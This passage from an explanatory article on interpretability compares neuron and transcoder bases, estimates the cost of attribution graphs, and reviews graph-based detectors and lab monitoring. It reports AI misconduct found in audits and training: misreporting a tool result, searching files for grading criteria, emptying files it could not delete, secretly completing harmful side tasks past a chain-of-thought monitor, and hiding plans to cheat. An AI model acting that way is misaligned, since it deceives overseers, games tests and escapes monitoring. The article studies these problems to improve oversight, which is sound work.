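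Others doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. It also cites Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, who put the share of leading models' internal computation that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Reactions at OpenAI were more positive, and one employee thought the essay might be a major moment in scientific history. OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

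### How many neurons does a model need?

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only some of its groups of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also sorted each neuron's activations by the circuits in which the neuron took part. Most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

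AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Given this description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, as are those for transcoder features. In a harder test, the model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

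The sparsity result looks less favorable on other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
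| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The 92.2% figure also excludes a group of neurons that are active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Counting that group, inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

By comparison, Anthropic's CLT for Haiku has an average of 235 active features per token. This comparison makes the CLT look better than it is, because replacing a model's MLP layers with a CLT changes its predictions far more than a 2.9% rise in loss would suggest. The neuron counts also cover everything the model does on a token, whereas the 200 neurons for verb agreement affect one choice between two words. An attribution graph explains a single output, so it should need far fewer neurons than the counts in the table.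 It is still unclear how many it needs for an answer more complicated than a verb form.

### Models that are sparse from the start

OpenAI researchers tried to train a model with readable units instead of looking for them in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), they forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed everything the task didn't require. The remaining circuits often contained neurons that match natural concepts, with a few connections that people could interpret directly.

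A model with sparser weights is easier to interpret but performs worse. The work's announcement, also titled *weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, therefore doesn't present the method as a way to pretrain frontier models. The main aim is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3. The researchers also have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an ordinary one. That would bring back the problem that transcoders have, because the sparse model might reach the same outputs by different steps.

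### What the choice would change in a graph

Neurons need no extra training, so using them would save the thousands of GPU-hours that training a CLT can take. Users would still need descriptions of each neuron's positive and negative activations, more than 900,000 in total for Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse model requires the most training because the developer has to train the whole model to be sparse.

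Neurons also stay in place when a developer fine-tunes the model. Friedman and Song found that a CLT explained much less of an answer after they edited the underlying fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviors that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model.

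A graph that includes every neuron has no error nodes, but nobody could read it. Once pruning removes most of the neurons, their contributions count as unexplained, just as those of pruned features do. Researchers can still look up any pruned neuron, whereas an error node has no contents to inspect.

Neurons are more faithful in one respect. They are parts of the original model, so they can't skip a step or memorize a passage that the model hasn't memorized. But they write only to their own layer, so neuron graphs should have long paths like those of PLTs. The edges between neurons are also less exact. If the two factors in a neuron's activation are 2 and 3, the activation is 6, and removing either factor reduces it to zero. Arora and colleagues credit each factor with 3, so the contributions add up to 6. If both factors doubled, these edges would predict an activation of 12, but the real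 activation would be 24. In a CLT's local replacement model, the contributions to a feature's preactivation add up exactly however much they change, although the feature itself is only an approximation.

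## Can circuit tracing move from research into production monitoring?

A developer could use attribution graphs to explain an incident after it has happened, to audit a model before release, or to watch live traffic for signs of trouble. Each use makes different demands:

| | Explaining an incident | Auditing before release | Watching live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Days | Weeks | Seconds |
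| False alarms | Tolerable, because experiments can test the explanation | Tolerable if people can check each one | Must be very rare, because almost all traffic is harmless |
| Coverage needed | The one answer that went wrong | Every behavior that could be dangerous | Every answer, including replies to deliberately odd prompts |
| Human labor | Hours per graph | Hours per graph, for selected answers | Almost none |

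Someone investigating an incident already knows which answer to trace. If the graph doesn't explain that answer, as happened on most of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, the investigator will notice and can try another method. An auditor has to choose which of countless possible answers to trace, and may mistake a graph that lacks the decisive step for evidence that nothing is wrong.

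False alarms matter most for live traffic. If a service produces a million answers a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, the staff would face 10,000 false alarms a day, too many to read a graph for each. Automatic grouping, as in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reduces this labor, but it starts from a finished graph, so it doesn't reduce the computation.

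### The cost of tracing a thousand tokens

A graph needs about one backward pass for each active feature it traces, and Ameisen and colleagues put the number of active features at around a hundred per token. Suppose a user writes a prompt of 100 tokens and the model answers with 1,000. The following figures are arithmetic from these numbers, not measurements. They assume that each graph explains only the token the model actually produced:

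| What the developer traces | Backward passes |
|---|---|
| A separate, complete graph for every token of the answer | About 60 million |
| A separate graph for every token, limited to 7,500 features | About 7.5 million |
| One shared graph for all 1,000 tokens | About 111,000 |
| One complete graph for the last token only | About 110,000 |

Sharing edges across an answer's tokens saves many more passes than circuit-tracer's default limit of 7,500 features does. A feature's incoming edges come only from earlier layers and from the same or earlier tokens, so they stay the same whichever later token a researcher wants to explain. A developer could compute them once and reuse them for the rest of the answer. Explaining the whole answer would then take only slightly more passes than explaining its last token. With 235 active features per token, the average in Anthropic's transcoder for Claude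 3.5 Haiku, the shared graph would need about 260,000 passes.

Each of these passes takes less compute than a forward pass over the whole text, because it skips the MLP layers and covers only what comes before the target feature. But even if each took a hundredth of the compute, 111,000 of them would take about 1,100 times as much as one forward pass.

A linear probe multiplies activations that the model has already computed by learned weights and adds up the results, so it needs no backward pass. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe at one layer performs 2,304 multiplications per token, one for each dimension of the residual stream. The model itself performs more than two billion, so the probe adds about a millionth to the computation.

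Probes and circuit tracing could work together. If a probe flagged one answer in 1,000 and the developer traced only those, tracing would add roughly as much computing as the service already uses for its forward passes, which would be expensive but possible. The developer would then be using the graphs to explain suspicious answers rather than to find them, and any answer the probe missed would not be traced.

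### Detecting wrong steps from the shape of a graph

A monitor also has to work without a person reading the graphs. In October 2025, a team led by researchers at Meta tried automating this step in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), reduces each graph to a list of numbers and learns which numbers tend to go with mistakes.

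The team trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve problems step by step. They computed a graph for each step and pruned it to the nodes and edges that account for about 80% of the influence. Then they recorded statistics such as the number of active features, their average and maximum influence, and how densely the graph was connected. A gradient boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, used these statistics to predict whether each step was correct.

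The problems came from two datasets of artificial Boolean and arithmetic expressions and from GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. Llama 3.3 70B judged whether each step was correct. For the artificial problems, the team kept only the labels that a program confirmed. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses an earlier wrong number should count as correct.

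The table gives AUROC scores, the probability in percent that a randomly chosen wrong step looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50:

| Detector | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRV trained on Boolean | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| CRV trained on arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| CRV trained on GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| CRV trained on all three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
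| Best score based on output probabilities | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |
| Best probe | 53.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 |

When CRV was trained and tested on the same kind of problem, it did better than every other method. Its lead over the probes was striking, but the probes may not have been strong baselines. They read the model's hidden state averaged over all the tokens of a step, which could easily blur the trace of a single wrong digit. A probe that read only the last token did slightly worse.

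CRV carried over poorly to new tasks. In six tests on kinds of problems it had not trained on, it beat the best score based on output probabilities only once, and it did worse than guessing in two. Training on all three datasets restored most of the performance. A developer would therefore need labeled mistakes from every kind of task the monitor should cover. This is a serious limitation for a safety monitor because the most worrying failures may be ones nobody has examples of.

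False alarms are a greater obstacle. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, CRV would also flag 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and about 80% in the other two datasets. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps are wrong, so in 100,000 steps CRV would catch 190 of the 200 wrong ones and raise about 79,000 false alarms. With a higher threshold, CRV would raise fewer false alarms but miss more wrong steps.

It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the graph's structure. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics on connections between nodes raised the false alarm rate only from 37% to 39%, while leaving out those on the influence and activation of individual features raised it to 49%. The team removed influence scores, which require a graph, together with activations, which don't, so their separate effects are unknown. A detector that uses only transcoder activations would need less compute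 and might keep some of the advantage.

The graphs were more useful for explaining a particular mistake. In one example, the model was calculating $7 \times ((5+9)+7)$ and, after correctly adding 5 and 9, it multiplied 7 by 14 too early. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the flag to a multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set this feature to zero, the model first added 7 to 14 and got the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that had been too weak. These are two chosen examples, but they show that the graphs can identify a specific part of the computation to change, which a probe's score can't do.

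The CRV paper describes the method as too computationally intensive to be a practical verifier and presents it as a scientific instrument for developers debugging a model.

### Detecting reasoning that doesn't match the computation

A wrong step isn't the same as a misleading one. A model can write a correct argument that had no role in how it chose its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect this by comparing graphs with the written reasoning. Their method, CIE-Scorer, uses CRV's transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and works in four steps:

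1. It selects a few important tokens in each sentence. It drops the tokens about which the model was most certain, replaces each remaining candidate with another token, and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. Tokens whose replacement changes the meaning or the model's next predictions most are the likeliest to stay.
2. It traces a graph backward from the last selected token and includes only features at the selected tokens.
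3. A neural network turns each sentence's graph into a vector, which represents the internal computation. To represent the written reasoning, the method averages the model's hidden states at layer 15 over the sentence and maps the result into the same space.
4. It connects the sentences according to their order and similarity, once for each set of vectors, and measures the distance between the two resulting networks.

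The distance combines differences between the sentences with differences between their connections:

$$s = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \Big[\alpha\,(A_{ij} - B_{kl})^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|x_i - y_k\|^2\Big]\,\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}$$

Here $x_i$ and $A_{ij}$ are the sentence vectors and connections for the written reasoning, and $y_k$ and $B_{kl}$ are those for the internal computation. The weights $\pi$ match sentences in one network with sentences in the other, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two kinds of difference. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the method classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

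Shen and colleagues tested the method on FaithCoT-Bench, a set of written solutions that people have labeled as faithful or unfaithful. The table gives the share of solutions each method classified correctly, in percent:

| Dataset | Best method without circuits | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA (logic) | 57.5 | Out of memory | 69.0 |
| TruthfulQA (facts) | 67.8 | 68.0 | 78.0 |
| AQuA (math) | 73.7 | 63.0 | 77.0 |
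| HLE-Bio (biology) | 70.2 | Out of memory | 78.0 |

CIE-Scorer also had the highest F1 score on every dataset, but its F1 lead was only 1.4 to 4.2 points. F1 penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On AQuA and HLE-Bio, the most accurate competitor was a language model that judged the reasoning by reading it, without access to activations.

The AQuA and HLE-Bio scores are swapped in another table, although the efficiency figures agree with the version above. The accuracies for the two circuit-based methods are all whole numbers, while most of the others are not, so the researchers may have scored the two groups on different test samples. If whole-number percentages mean that about 100 solutions were tested, the margin of error is roughly eight points, which is larger than the lead on AQuA.

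A more basic problem is that people assigned the labels by looking for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as a justification made up after the answer or a chain of steps that doesn't depend on the question. The researchers then trained the networks to make the distance small for solutions with one label and large for those with the other. A high score therefore shows that the detector matches human judgments, but not that it can detect a mismatch that leaves no sign in the text. Detecting such mismatches is the main reason to look inside the model. The representation of the "written" reasoning also comes from the model's hidden states, so the method compares two descriptions of the model's internals.

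Performance on new subjects was uneven. On LogicQA, a detector trained on TruthfulQA reached 90.5% of the F1 score of one trained on LogicQA itself, and a detector trained on HLE-Bio did slightly better than the LogicQA-trained one. But in most transfers to or from AQuA, a mathematics dataset, the detector scored less than half as high as one trained on the target dataset. As with CRV, what the detectors learned about mathematics had little in common with what they learned about other subjects.

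The method's clearest advance is in efficiency. CIE-Scorer traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half as much memory. It ran on all four datasets on a single 80 GB A100 GPU, whereas CRV ran out of memory on two. The shared graph for a 1,000-token answer would still need about 35,000 backward passes if the number of passes fell in proportion to the number of traced tokens. Choosing which tokens to trace also takes computation, because the model has to rewrite part of a sentence for every candidate.

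### Graphs before a release

The clearest published examples of attribution graphs in a release process are in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes how the company tested the model before release. Anthropic described the graphs as one of several interpretability methods it was trying out as practical tools. It built them with crosscoders, another kind of sparse dictionary, instead of the cross-layer transcoders of 2025.

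One graph concerned a false report of a tool's output. During an automated audit, the model called a tool that returned 492 as the answer to a math problem. The correct answer was 491, and the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers asked whether the model had misreported the result deliberately.

The graph suggested a more harmless cause. The model had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 91 carried that result forward and outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's output. But deception features were also active after the model had written 491, and a separate model trained to describe activations in words produced descriptions that mentioned deception at that point too. Anthropic concluded that the model had copied its own earlier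 result without intending to deceive, and that it then recognized its report was misleading.

The other graph examined a problem from training, in which the model calculated that a triangle's area was 24 but kept writing 48 and complained that it couldn't stop. The training data mistakenly listed 48 as the correct answer, and the model had been rewarded for giving it. The graph traced "48" back to a feature that promotes this number and was already active while the model read the problem. This supports the explanation that the model had memorized the wrong answer, which then competed with its reasoning. Anthropic saw no such distress in ordinary use during its pilot and did not expect it to be common outside training.

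In both cases, researchers found the problem by other methods and used the graph to help explain it. They found the false tool report through the automated audit of thousands of transcripts, and the repeated 48 through a review of the training data. Neither graph appears to have affected the release. Anthropic wrote that none of the increases in misaligned behavior it had observed was large enough to affect its deployment assessment, and it released the model under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

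The first case also shows that a graph can add causal information to a feature monitor. The active deception features showed that the model represented something about deception, but not that this had caused the false report. The graph separated what caused the model to report that number from what it represented afterward. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also suppressed the "ends in 91" feature and checked whether the model then reported 492, but they describe no such test.

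Graphs can also help a developer compare a model before and after further training. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses transcoders, called adapters, that represent only what reasoning training changed. One graph shows what leads a reasoning model to write "Wait" before it reconsiders an answer. The strongest contributions come from adapter features that promote such words. The researchers saw similar graphs for other examples, including one where a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse the model. These graphs are easier to read because they treat the original model only as a channel between adapter features, but they leave out how the original model's own computation contributes to the decision to reconsider.

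### What laboratories use for monitoring

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists recurring interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoder features, vectors for emotions and personality traits, and models that describe activations in words. The list does not include attribution graphs. The researchers sometimes calculated how much individual features affected an output, but this shows much less than a graph of how features affect one another.

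The main new application was large-scale monitoring during training. The team chose features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior and awareness of being tested. It then regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those where a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading a text about deception. People reviewed only the most worrying groups.

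One alarm came from a feature for strategic manipulation, which was active while the model searched the file system for how its task would be graded, and it eventually found the criteria. In another episode, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt was active while it considered doing this. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes the same kind of monitoring.

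This procedure suits a large volume of text because reading a feature takes little more compute than using a probe, a language model then removes most false alarms, and people see only what remains. But when the team changed the activations of features related to forbidden actions, some features made such actions more likely in one context and less likely in another, where they apparently made the model more aware of the violation. An alarm therefore identifies a transcript worth reading but doesn't explain the model's behavior.

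AI companies also use probes on live traffic. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its probe research had informed the probes that help detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Its researchers had found that probes trained on short texts often fail on long ones, so they designed new ones for long texts. The same month, Anthropic described a production system that combines a probe with separate classifiers and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. CRV's false alarm rates are hundreds of times higher, although they are not directly comparable because CRV looks for faulty reasoning rather than harmful requests.

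A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads another model's output, including its reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, similar to the one it was using internally, on SHADE-Arena, where a model must complete an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. Mythos Preview completed the harmful task unnoticed in about 4% to 5% of runs, compared with 0% to 3% when Opus 4.6 was the model being monitored. The monitor wrongly flagged about 2% of runs that contained only the ordinary task.

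Mythos Preview's rate was higher because it kept its written reasoning on the ordinary task. Opus 4.6, when it had plenty of room to think, mentioned the harmful task in its reasoning on nearly every attempt, and the monitor detected it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique concerning a later model, argues more generally that chain-of-thought monitoring misses reasoning that never appears in the text. It adds that evaluators from the same model family may share the same assumptions, but stresses that this doesn't show the model to be unsafe.

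Written reasoning still contains a lot of usable information. Anthropic trained two copies of the Mythos Preview base model on math solutions, one with the original reasoning and one with another model's paraphrase of it. The two performed about equally well. If the original wording had contained a hidden code, the paraphrase should have destroyed it and lowered performance. The test covers only math, and it rules out just one way of hiding information, since a model can also leave something out.

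### Will tracing become routine?

One argument that circuit tracing could become part of ordinary audits is that its costs are falling. Ameisen and colleagues argue that training a cross-layer transcoder is a large initial expense that can be spread over many graphs. Language models can now label and group the features in a graph for less than a dollar, and token selection reduces the number of backward passes. Researchers have also used graphs on Opus 4.6, which shows that the method works on a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least for selected questions.

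Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more skeptical of the underlying technology. In March 2025, it reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of data not seen in training. The team therefore made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. In December 2025, it argued that interpretability researchers should measure their progress on practical tasks and try simple methods first.

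The DeepMind test used sparse autoencoders to classify requests. It did not test attribution graphs or try to explain an answer. When a developer has many labeled examples of what it wants to detect, a probe can learn the distinction directly, and a dictionary of features may only discard useful information. A graph is more useful when nobody has labeled examples, or when two different mechanisms could have produced the same output, as with the false tool report.

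CRV beat the probes on all three datasets, but it required far more computation, raised many false alarms, and was compared with probes that may have been weak. On unfamiliar tasks, it usually lost to a score calculated from the model's output alone. The evidence therefore clearly favors probes and chain-of-thought monitors for live traffic. It is less clear for audits, because no published experiment compares auditors who have attribution graphs with equally skilled auditors who don't.

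Attribution graphs would have the greatest advantage over chain-of-thought monitors on a model that hides its reasoning. Training can produce such a model by accident. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it.

No one appears to have published a test of attribution graphs on a model trained to conceal its reasoning in this way. The version of Haiku with a hidden goal comes closest, but Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal and traced ordinary replies rather than a written chain of thought. The CRV team avoided advanced reasoning models because the models' search and backtracking could obscure the individual steps. The FaithCoT-Bench experiments used unfaithful solutions that human readers could recognize from the text.
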